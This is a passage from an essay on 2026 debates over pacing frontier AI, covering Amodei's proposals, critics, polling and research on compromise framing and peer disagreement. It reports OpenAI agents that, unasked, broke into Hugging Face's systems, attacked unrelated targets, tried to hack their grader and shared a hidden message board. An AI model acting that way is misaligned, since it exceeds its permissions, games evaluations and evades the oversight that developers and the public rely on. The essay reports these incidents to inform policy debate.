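His other reason was an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. Without being asked, the agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with the task. They also tried to hack the software that was grading them. Amodei wrote that they behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", in which individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the models OpenAI was training had shared what amounted to a message board for months, and that the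 company noticed this only after the break-in.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He didn't want other developers to treat this as only OpenAI's problem, since all of them, including Anthropic, had had similar but milder incidents.

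He proposed three steps, which didn't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access its employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements of this kind would raise legal problems, so the companies would need help from governments.
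3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Amodei still thought that slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models at the time were too weak to pursue a plan coherently or deceive anyone very well. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models could teach researchers a lot about what goes wrong and why, so one or two extra years might greatly reduce the risk.

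This is a good argument about when to use a limited delay. If the world can delay AI by only one year, researchers should have that year when the models are most informative. But the argument doesn't justify waiting to prepare. The signatories of the 2023 letter had said they would use the time to write shared safety protocols and arrange outside audits, which didn't require better models. Amodei himself now lists public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down, and the public could have deliberated in 2023 as well. According to the July letter, the world had no tools for controlling the pace of AI, but people could have been building them for the previous three years.

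### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, in a sequel, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles, some of which also appear in the federal bills of that winter:

1. Companies must assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test the models.
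3. Every frontier developer must admit embedded evaluators.
4. After a company builds a significantly more capable model, it must wait before using it to improve future ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it.
5. The government must be able to pace the frontier more generally, by blocking the training or release of models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards.

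He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He said that democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, and that the benefits were great. He also said that safe AI was possible and that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei was asking for a legal minimum. Amodei opposed any broad federal override of state laws and thought a company that followed the new rules should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. This was much more than Anthropic had wanted from governments in 2024. Mowshowitz agreed with him about state laws and liability, but thought even the best current practice at Anthropic was "woefully inadequate", so making other companies copy it would not be enough.

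Amodei also cited a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he said advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. This was a notable change of tone from September, when reporters asked President Trump about the calls for a slowdown. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). In five national polls in 2026, however, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters asked different questions, so the range doesn't show a trend, but a slowdown was clearly within the Overton window for voters, and may always have been.

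### What pacing would involve

In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant. Opponents could therefore attack things its supporters didn't want, and supporters could promise benefits it wouldn't bring. Leicht, who had called a pause "bad policy and worse politics" in March, was more sympathetic to pacing.

He defined pacing as choosing how fast AI development goes, and separated it from safety regulation in general. Someone can want strict rules for dangerous models without caring about speed, or oppose most rules and still want more time for hospitals and legislatures to adapt. He distinguished three ways of pacing development and thought lasting success would need all three in sequence.

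Input limits restrict the resources that go into improving AI, above all computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a detailed version in which companies would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would check, and the companies would then move most of it from research on capabilities to other uses. In their illustration, a company cuts the research share from 64% to 19% and more than doubles the share that serves customers. The company would still earn money, which makes this kind of limit easy to agree to. Leicht objects that it also seems fairly easy to game.

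Safety gates require a developer to meet a safety standard before it goes further. RSPs were originally gates, and Amodei's fifth principle would put a similar one into law. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares relying on gates to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The driver may know exactly where the edge is and still find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. Westover also thinks nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under great pressure to say yes, and companies might carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

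Speed limits, such as Amodei's waiting period, allow only so much progress at a time. Their weakness is that progress is hard to measure. Amodei's rule applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its model a little every week might argue that no single step was significant. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common ceilings based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and stay below them until people understand AI behaviour better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) liked the idea but pointed out that developers could game this measure too. For example, they could train a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would do badly at predicting ordinary text.

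These researchers belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much time Amodei's measures would gain. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for their own plan.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
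| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Six-week delay to one training run, which Anthropic announced | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| Cap of 15% on computing power for capabilities research | About a year until an "intelligence explosion" |

The six-week delay achieves so little in the model because Anthropic's researchers keep working during it. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are very uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumption that the waiting periods would cover every small improvement. Still, if the figures are even roughly right, two policies that both count as "pacing" can differ a hundredfold in how much they slow AI down.

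### Too little, too much, or the wrong people

Pause advocates gave Amodei's plan a mixed reception. Lifland fully supported the first three principles and called the waiting period promising. But he wanted developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, with negotiations for an international slowdown to follow. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thought it would take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Because that was far longer than the American lead over China, he considered an agreement with China probably essential.

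Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long the safety work will take. If Amodei is right, pacing could be enough, and a long pause would postpone cures for diseases without making anyone much safer. But a few months of delay will leave most of the danger in place if Lifland is right. A slowdown halfway between their proposals might well be too short to work on Lifland's view and longer than necessary on Amodei's.

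Other advocates of stopping went further. Yoshua Bengio wrote an open letter asking employees of frontier companies to consider leaving, according to Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*. Someone who shares this view will not see the July signatories as moderates, because they warned of the danger but kept building the systems.

Critics on the other side thought that even preparing to slow down was dangerous. Mowshowitz reports that many of them expected any such agreement to lead to international tyranny, whatever its terms, or attributed the letter to greed or delusion. Noahpinion published a more careful challenge, asking what "pacing" meant and whether the argument behind the letter was sound. The concern about China also has some merit, because a country that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead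 and colleagues, 2026) answers that Chinese companies learn from American models and may steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would slow China as well. That reduces the disadvantage of slowing down alone but probably doesn't remove it.

Some accelerationist arguments favoured pacing. Leicht thinks the worst outcome for people who love the technology is a full government crackdown, close to nationalisation, which becomes more likely if AI frightens politicians who have no better tool ready. They might shut down a lab or two, or summon the chief executives and ban AI from improving AI. A modest speed limit now could prevent this. The writer Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, summed up a similar idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Pacing can appeal both to people who want less AI and to people who want more of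 it sooner, which helps explain why it sounded moderate.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objected that the proposals came from Amodei. He believed Amodei meant what he wrote, but thought Amodei's worry "takes a back seat" to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering. Karpf argued that all of Amodei's proposals benefited Anthropic, which already did much of what it wanted the law to require of its competitors.

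Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf pointed out that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would sit beside people with the same skills who might earn five times as much, and would eventually apply for a job there. If the industry raised the evaluators' pay to match, it would be paying its own inspectors. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that depended on Enron for business and failed to stop its fraud.

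Amodei's November principles partly address this, because they would make the evaluators compulsory and add government testing. METR had also contradicted Anthropic, saying that the company's public risk report understated how fast its research was accelerating. But the evaluators have no power to stop a training run, and until a law passes, they can work at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic lets them.

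The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed moving the decision from companies and governments to a citizens' assembly that would be independent of both and represent humanity's diversity. Some people in the industry share part of this concern. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, said that democratic processes, rather than individual labs, should determine the pace. An assembly would be well placed to decide how much risk people will accept in exchange for faster cures or higher incomes. It would still need experts to tell it how large the risk is, and many of the best-informed experts work for the companies it would govern.

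### New evidence or new incentives

The evidence had changed. In January Amodei was arguing mostly from what future systems might do. By September AI had sped up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Hendrix reports that agents operated by Anthropic and Meta had also intruded on other organisations' systems. People with different interests drew similar conclusions from this. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the July letter, though many of them would gain nothing from a rule that protected Anthropic's lead.

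Anthropic's incentives had changed as well. It filed a draft for its public offering in early June, according to The Decoder, and by September Karpf considered it the leader in the AI race. A leader has less to lose from an agreement that slows everyone down. Amodei said openly that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The government had also restricted Anthropic's models at short notice that summer, so the company had reason to prefer the "well-defined administrative process" that Amodei asked for in November.

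Anthropic's shares rose about 8% when Amodei announced the waiting period and the training delay, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Investors may have expected rules to protect the company's lead, or they may just have thought the measures would cost little. One day's trading isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and it doesn't show what Amodei was thinking.

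Incentives alone don't explain the timing well. Anthropic was already competing hard in January, and could have asked then for rules that suited it without proposing to slow itself down. Incentives better explain the details. The company proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days but adopted 14 days for itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the reason a company would give, that no lab can slow down alone without falling behind. That constraint is real, but a company that wanted to keep its lead would also cite it.

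Most likely, new evidence persuaded Amodei that AI was moving too fast, and Anthropic's interests influenced how much slowing he thought reasonable. Neither makes his proposals right or wrong. But the evidence counts against his January description of the people who forecast extinction. They had warned for years about AI that speeds up AI research and AI that acts against its developers' wishes, and both had now appeared. This doesn't prove their forecast, but it should make their arguments harder to dismiss as quasi-religious.

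Amodei's position could change again. He wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That leaves the judgement with Anthropic, as its 2023 policy did.

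## What the cases share, and who gains from the middle

Amodei's call for pacing was one of at least six prominent claims to the middle ground between 2023 and 2026.

| Who claimed the middle | Ends they named | How people at the ends responded | What the claimant could gain | What the claimant could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals and Amodei, on responsible scaling (2023) | A moratorium; unconcern about catastrophe, or building at full speed | Pause advocates rejected the description | Continued development, and influence over later laws | Sales and rank, if tests forced a pause |
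| Wiener, on SB 1047 (2024) | State licensing; voluntary promises | Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI opposed the bill | A safety law that could pass | Supporters who wanted something stricter |
| Newsom, on his veto and SB 53 (2024–25) | Doing nothing; SB 1047 | Supporters of SB 1047 said it was already modest; some large companies fought SB 53 too | Credit for acting, without driving AI companies away | Goodwill on both sides |
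| Narayanan and Kapoor, on normal technology (2025) | Utopian and dystopian visions of superintelligence | Lifland found their forecast plausible but not the likeliest | Influence with policymakers | Their reputation as forecasters |
| Shlegeris, on working as a moderate (2025) | Radicals such as MIRI; he named no opposite end | Many readers disputed the word "radical" | Access to AI companies' staff | Freedom to criticise those companies publicly |
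| Amodei, on pacing (2026) | Not building AI; building it too fast | Lifland backed much of the plan but wanted a pause; accelerationists disagreed among themselves | Time for safety work without losing ground to competitors | Some speed |

Hardly anyone placed at the extremes agreed that they belonged there. Whether a person or proposal counted as moderate also depended on who was describing it. Wiener presented SB 1047 as the mild alternative to licensing, and four months later Newsom treated it as the strict extreme. Amodei placed himself in the middle in 2023, counted as a racer by Tegmark's test in 2025, and appeared as a "doomer" in AFP's explainer in 2026.

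The claims are about different things. Narayanan and Kapoor made a forecast, whose accuracy doesn't depend on what anyone else believes. Newsom and Amodei recommended a policy as the best one. Karnofsky defended responsible scaling as something many people could accept, and Shlegeris described a way of working. Evidence that would refute one of these claims might not affect the others.

The claimants also had very different amounts of power. Shlegeris could only ask companies to adopt his measures, and Wiener needed a legislative majority and the governor's signature. Newsom could veto a bill, and Amodei ran one of the companies that would have had to pause. When people with that much power call a stricter policy unrealistic, they are partly predicting what they themselves will do.

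Some of the extremes were closer than others to positions people actually held. Newsom's strict extreme was a bill that California's legislature had passed. But the second extreme Amodei named in 2026 was defined as moving too fast, and no opponent could have recognised themselves in it, because nobody describes their own preferred speed that way.

### Why people choose the middle option

People choose an option more often when they see it between two more extreme ones. Researchers call this the compromise effect. Simonson (1989) predicted the effect in *Choice Based on Reasons* and tested it on students choosing between consumer products.

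In the main experiment, 372 marketing students chose from small sets of products, each described by two features. One calculator had 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair within two years. 48% of students chose it when the other options were a simpler, more reliable model and a fancier, less reliable one, but only 26% did when both alternatives were fancier and less reliable. Across five kinds of product, a product's share was about 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was in the middle. The gain was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases.

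Simonson also tested the effect of an option that nobody could choose. Half the students preferred an apartment six miles away to one in better condition eleven miles away. When the list included a shabbier apartment one mile away, marked as unavailable, 66% chose the one at six miles. If policy works the same way, even an unachievable proposal can make a less extreme one look moderate. Many people in 2023 thought a moratorium couldn't be achieved, but mentioning it could still have made responsible scaling more attractive.

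He argued that people who aren't sure what they want look for a reason to choose something, and an option's being in the middle is one. He asked 21 graduate students to think aloud as they chose. Those who picked the middle option deliberated longer and more often said the choice was hard, and most of them gave its middle position as their reason.

Another 100 students predicted how a class would judge each choice. They expected middle options to attract less criticism but to be no easier to justify. Sixty-five said they would be more likely to criticise a person who tends to avoid the middle, and 35 said a person who tends to choose it. Some described people who habitually choose the middle as "wishy washy". Simonson had also expected the effect to be stronger among students who thought they would have to defend their choices in class. It was stronger in a pilot with 147 students, but the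 difference was not significant in the main experiment.

Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, found the same aversion to extremes in further consumer studies. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) accepts that people avoid extremes but questions whether an option's position fully explains this. *The Limits of Attraction* gives a reason for caution about this kind of research in general. It examines a related finding, the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes a similar but better one more popular. The researchers knew of only five studies that had found this effect with options that were not highly stylised. A stylised study might ask people to compare televisions with quality scores of 7.3 and 8.8, whereas real shoppers look at the picture.

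These results are probably relevant to AI policy, because the compromise effect should be strongest among people without firm preferences, and few legislators had firm preferences about frontier AI in 2023. But a safety policy can fail, whereas a student who prefers more functions to fewer repairs can't be mistaken about that preference. Political opponents can also add extreme options of their own. The compromise effect helps explain why centrist framing persuades people, but it gives no reason to think that the middle policy is better.

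### Whether radicals make moderates more popular

A social movement's radical members can affect support for its moderate ones, which is called a radical flank effect. The effect could be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public blames them for what the radicals do.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Participants first read about one campaign group, whose aims and methods varied from reader to reader, and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was always the same.

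The first experiment was about animal rights. Depending on the description participants read, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to the use of animals. Its members either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic, doused meat trucks in blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence. The second experiment was about climate change, and the researchers registered their predictions for it in advance. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels from cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year. Some participants read that its activists had damaged property and thrown stones at employees' cars.

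Radical methods made the moderate group more popular. Average support for it rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second, which used a much longer scale. Both increases are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants in the second experiment also became slightly more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. The radical group lost support when it used radical methods, but support for the movement's broader goals did not fall.

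People who want to stop AI development are radical mostly in their aims, not their tactics. MIRI publishes arguments and PauseAI campaigns peacefully. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that MIRI increases public support for Shlegeris or Anthropic. A 20-year ban might still make a six-month pause look moderate. The experiments did not test this, because Simpson and colleagues measured support for groups, not proposals.

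Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design may have favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which made the contrast easy to notice. If weeks had passed, they might have remembered only that animal rights activists throw blood at trucks. Opponents can also try to persuade the public that the radicals and the moderates are the same people. In the AI debate, people often use "doomer" both for companies that sell AI and for campaigners who want to shut it down.

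There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI. Two message tests suggest where to begin a conversation about AI risk, but neither varied how radical the speaker was. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 respondents in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. One argument for safety guardrails worked with all four groups. It started with familiar problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and only then to catastrophe.

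### Where the public's middle is

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In February 2026, 63% of adults said so, while 19% thought the pace about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% weren't sure (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said too fast, with majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

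"About right" is the middle answer to this question, and it lost heavily in both polls. A middle option doesn't attract many people who already have a view, though it may attract those who don't. The share who said "too fast" was almost identical in the two polls, but "about right" did eight points better in the AP-NORC poll, which recorded almost nobody as unsure. Opinion may have changed in the seven months between the polls, but the difference would also fit Simonson's explanation if undecided people had to pick an answer.

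Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want anything from better testing to a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a more detailed survey, which the institute commissioned in June. The survey asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels to choose between two approaches at a time.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
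| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |

Mandatory standards beat each alternative head-to-head. This can't be a compromise effect in Simonson's sense, because a choice between two options has no middle, so the result is better evidence that voters really prefer standards than a three-option question would have been.

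The wording probably helped the standards option, though. That option was described as a way to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons and to prevent AI from escaping human control. The "no regulation" option put all the responsibility for illegal activity on users. The ban, which the institute calls "outright", would have applied only to systems more powerful than today's, and only until research proved them safe. That is a conditional pause, fairly close to what many signatories of the 2023 letter wanted, so someone could have reported the question as a choice between standards and a pause.

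The format of a question also affects the answers. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, but only 21% chose the similar ban on AI more powerful than today's over standards. The results differ partly because AI smarter than humans is a higher threshold, and partly because agreeing with a statement doesn't require voters to reject an alternative. Advocates and opponents of a pause can therefore each quote an accurate figure from the same survey to support their side.

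The institute found that support for banning local data centres also depended on the alternative offered. 57% chose a ban when the alternative was a data centre with no rules for AI, but 38% did when the alternative came with safety rules and job protections. A legislator who saw only one of these figures could badly misjudge how popular a ban was.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. At least a third must have supported both, and these people evidently don't see regulation and a pause as opposing positions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US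 Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. These findings are compatible, since someone can want slower progress in general and no progress towards superintelligence.

By mid-2026, the public's middle was stricter than the one insiders had claimed a few years earlier. Voters preferred compulsory policies to voluntary ones, which ARC Evals had called pragmatic in 2023, by about three to one. They preferred formal review to a "light touch", Wiener's own phrase for SB 1047, by more than three to one. In this survey, the proposal closest to what voters preferred would be something like the MONITOR Act, which its critics are unlikely to call moderate. A politician can't dismiss compulsory review of frontier models as too extreme for the public, though voters may be wrong and few have studied the subject.

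### What developers gain

A developer seen as moderate gains legitimacy, which AI companies lack. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. The reputation also helps the developer recruit. Some people joined Anthropic partly because they believed its early commitments would bind it.

Influence over rules is probably worth more. Leicht explains in *Anthropic Against Itself*, an essay from late 2025, that Anthropic usually places itself between safety organisations and the rest of the industry, so people in Washington use its position to judge how offensive a policy is. If Anthropic supports a bill, they reason, it "can't be that toxic". This gives one company considerable influence over which bills count as reasonable, since its opposition alone can make a bill seem extreme.

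The general danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it for a 2024 study. The experts mainly worried that companies would secure no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way companies gain influence, while fewer mentioned direct advocacy. Centrist framing is one way to set an agenda, because whoever defines the extremes of a debate largely decides which proposals people take seriously.

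This worry applies partly to SB 53. Legislators built the law on frameworks that companies had drafted, which made it workable but meant they were improving an industry proposal instead of first asking what the public needed. The worry applies less to the federal bills of late 2026, which would let the government block dangerous models.

Accusations of regulatory capture also come from opposite sides. Accelerationists say leading developers want strict rules to crush smaller competitors, while safety advocates say these companies want weak rules to avoid interference. Both could be true of a company that wants rules strict enough to burden startups but too weak to slow its own research. But each accusation needs evidence about a particular rule. New York, for example, has a duty that applies only to companies with very large revenues, which makes it poorly suited to crushing startups.

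Claiming the middle also has drawbacks for developers. Leicht thinks Anthropic wants to be a neutral source of information about AI as well as a political advocate, but can't keep doing both. If it reports that criminals have used its model for a cyberattack, opponents can say it is frightening people to get its preferred law passed. They may then discount whatever it publishes next, which gives Anthropic a reason to publish something more alarming. By late 2025, the company had not been invited to a White House event, and David Sacks had repeatedly criticised it. Leicht doubted that a "slightly more thoughtful tech company" would appeal to many members of a polarised Congress, beyond perhaps five Democratic senators.

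### What advocates and politicians gain

Advocates gain access to companies, which will listen to Shlegeris's requests partly because he isn't asking them to close. A developer's endorsement also gives advocates an answer when opponents say that a bill would destroy the industry, but advocates come to depend on what the developer will endorse. A developer's support doesn't guarantee success either. Leicht points out that Anthropic tried to advance a compromise on SB 1047 and failed, and he suspects that SB 53 would probably have passed without the company's help.

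For politicians, the main benefit of the middle ground is protection from criticism. Simonson's students expected people to criticise the middle option less, though they didn't expect it to be easier to justify. This describes Newsom's position quite well, since he could present SB 53 as a balance without saying how much safety he had traded for how much innovation. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Respondents didn't have to choose between the two, so a politician who promises both can please most of them.

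Politicians may find the middle especially tempting because neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the same poll, Labow reports, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A politician who takes a strong position can't count on the party's reputation for protection.

Political funds can make that position politically riskier. Leading the Future and Public First are rival super PACs, American political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Leicht describes Leading the Future as accelerationist and Public First as the AI safety movement's response to it. Candidates who support strict rules may face an expensive campaign against them, and candidates who oppose all rules may face one from the other side.

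Such funds are also awkward for a developer that wants to look moderate. Leicht thought in late 2025 that Anthropic or its staff might well give to Public First, and that opponents would then accuse the company of "bankrolling the decelerationists". He suggested that its leaders could at least distance the company from the money, as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had done by investing in super PACs himself. This would protect Anthropic's image but make it harder for voters to see who was paying for what. The public has an interest in knowing about a company's donations as well as how it describes itself, because the donations are a better guide to its politics.

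Leicht expected future AI laws to pass more because one side won than because they were sound compromises. If he is right, an endorsement from a company in the middle will matter less. None of the federal bills had passed by early December 2026, so it was too early to tell.

### When the public gains

The public gains from a compromise if it lasts. Companies and agencies need years to build testing and security, and they will invest less if they expect the next government to abolish the rules. That is less likely to happen to a law that both parties support. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, so a law that sets such standards should have a decent chance of surviving an election.

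Broad support isn't enough, however. Many people accepted responsible scaling in 2023, but nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the company's duty to stop, and most of the people an accident would harm had no part in the agreement. A compromise serves them only if someone represents their interests during the negotiations and can enforce the agreement afterwards.

### How to test a claim to the middle

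Someone who benefits from a position may still be sincere and right. Quartz wrote that the argument in Amodei's January essay might be sincere even though its timing was "marketing-grade", since Anthropic updated its chatbot the same day. Every side in this debate has interests, so dismissing everyone who stands to gain would leave almost nobody to listen to. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, campaign groups need donations, and academics with a calming message receive invitations to speak.

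The interests of the person or company making an argument should affect which parts of it people check. Anyone can assess Amodei's claim that researchers learn more from current models than they did from those of 2023. But when a company reports that its own model hasn't crossed a threshold, outsiders mostly have to trust the company, so an outside evaluator is much more useful there.

One test of a middle position is whether its holder gives up anything to keep it. Anthropic made sacrifices when it kept its safeguards against biological weapons and delayed a training run, which is a reason to believe that it takes the danger seriously. But it withdrew its promise to stop, and keeping that promise would have required a far larger sacrifice. Newsom signed SB 53 against the wishes of some of the industry's largest companies.

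This test has limits. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay, so an apparent sacrifice can benefit whoever makes it. How much someone gives up for a position also doesn't show whether the position is correct. Narayanan and Kapoor gave up little by saying that AI will spread slowly through the economy, and on jobs they have been right so far.

A second test is whether the position stays the same when the extremes of the debate change. A senator who always backs a pause half as long as the longest anyone has proposed would fail this test. Karnofsky does well on it, because he could have defended responsible scaling in the same way if the most extreme proposal had been a one-week pause or a permanent ban.

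Amodei's position moved between 2023 and 2026, but he cited new evidence about AI, and new evidence ought to change people's minds. It would be easier to tell a change based on evidence from a convenient one if he had said in 2023 what evidence would persuade him to slow down.

Shlegeris would fail the second test, but that wouldn't count against him. He asks companies for slightly more than they already do, so if they became more careful, he would ask for something stricter. This is a sensible way to bargain as long as nobody mistakes his latest request for an estimate of how much safety is enough. Newsom's case is harder to judge, because his calls for balance don't show what he would have done if the legislature had sent him SB 53 first, with nothing stricter to compare it to. He might have signed it anyway, or he might have found that it too upset the balance.

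## Should disputed probabilities of catastrophe be averaged?

People who can't tell which expert is right about AI may split the difference and believe something in between. As a rule for belief, this has better support than the argument to moderation, because a disagreement between well-informed people is evidence that at least one of them has made a mistake. Philosophers disagree about how someone should respond to discovering such a disagreement.

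### The case for moving towards a peer

The philosophical debate is mostly about "epistemic peers", people who are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who work out shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have done this for years, and when they disagree, each is right about as often as the other. This time one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become less confident, and should probably treat the two answers as about equally likely.

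Christensen thinks the friends should divide their confidence between the two answers rather than settle on $44, the halfway figure, which neither calculation supports. When the opinions are themselves probabilities, his advice is closer to averaging. If two equally good meteorologists study the same data and one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%, he thinks each should move towards the other.

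Christensen thinks it is hard to maintain that both opinions are reasonable when a lot depends on the answer. In his example, two doctors have the same evidence about a dying patient. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, while the other is only 35% confident in it. The first doctor can't sensibly admit that 35% is just as well supported and then order the treatment anyway. An AI developer has the same problem if it calls other people's higher estimates of the danger equally reasonable but acts only on its own.

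Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the "equal weight view", on which a peer's conclusion should count for as much as one's own. Suppose two friends are equally good at seeing which horse has won a race, but whenever they disagree, one of them is 70% confident of being right. After a hundred disagreements, this friend could conclude, without checking any results, that he had been right about 70 times and was the better judge. Elga considers this absurd. It would be absurd even if the friend were the better judge, since comparing their verdicts gives no evidence of that.

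### Whether the evidence still counts

Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view ignores how well each person has reasoned. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, and one becomes 80% confident of a hypothesis while the other becomes 20% confident. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that both should revise their opinions by the same amount if the evidence in fact makes the hypothesis unlikely and the first person has misread it.

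In another of his cases, the evidence supports only 30% confidence, but one peer thinks it supports 70% and the other 90%. They meet and settle on 80%. On the equal weight view, their new opinion is reasonable, even though both misjudged the evidence and neither has learned anything new about it.

On Kelly's "total evidence view", what a person should believe depends both on the original evidence and on what other people concluded from it. For example, a mathematician who has found a valid proof should still become less confident if one colleague after another checks it independently and calls it unsound.

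He seems right that evidence stays relevant after people have formed opinions about it. But his view is hard to follow, because people who misread the evidence usually think they have read it correctly. He also accepts that averaging can be reasonable for an outsider who knows only that two equally well-informed people say 20% and 80%. Many legislators and voters are roughly in that position on AI, but a researcher who can examine the arguments has less excuse for averaging.

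### Who is a peer on an unprecedented event

The friends in the restaurant know they are peers because they have checked their past answers. Nobody has a similar record of predicting human extinction, because it has never happened, and if it did, no one would be left to check the predictions.

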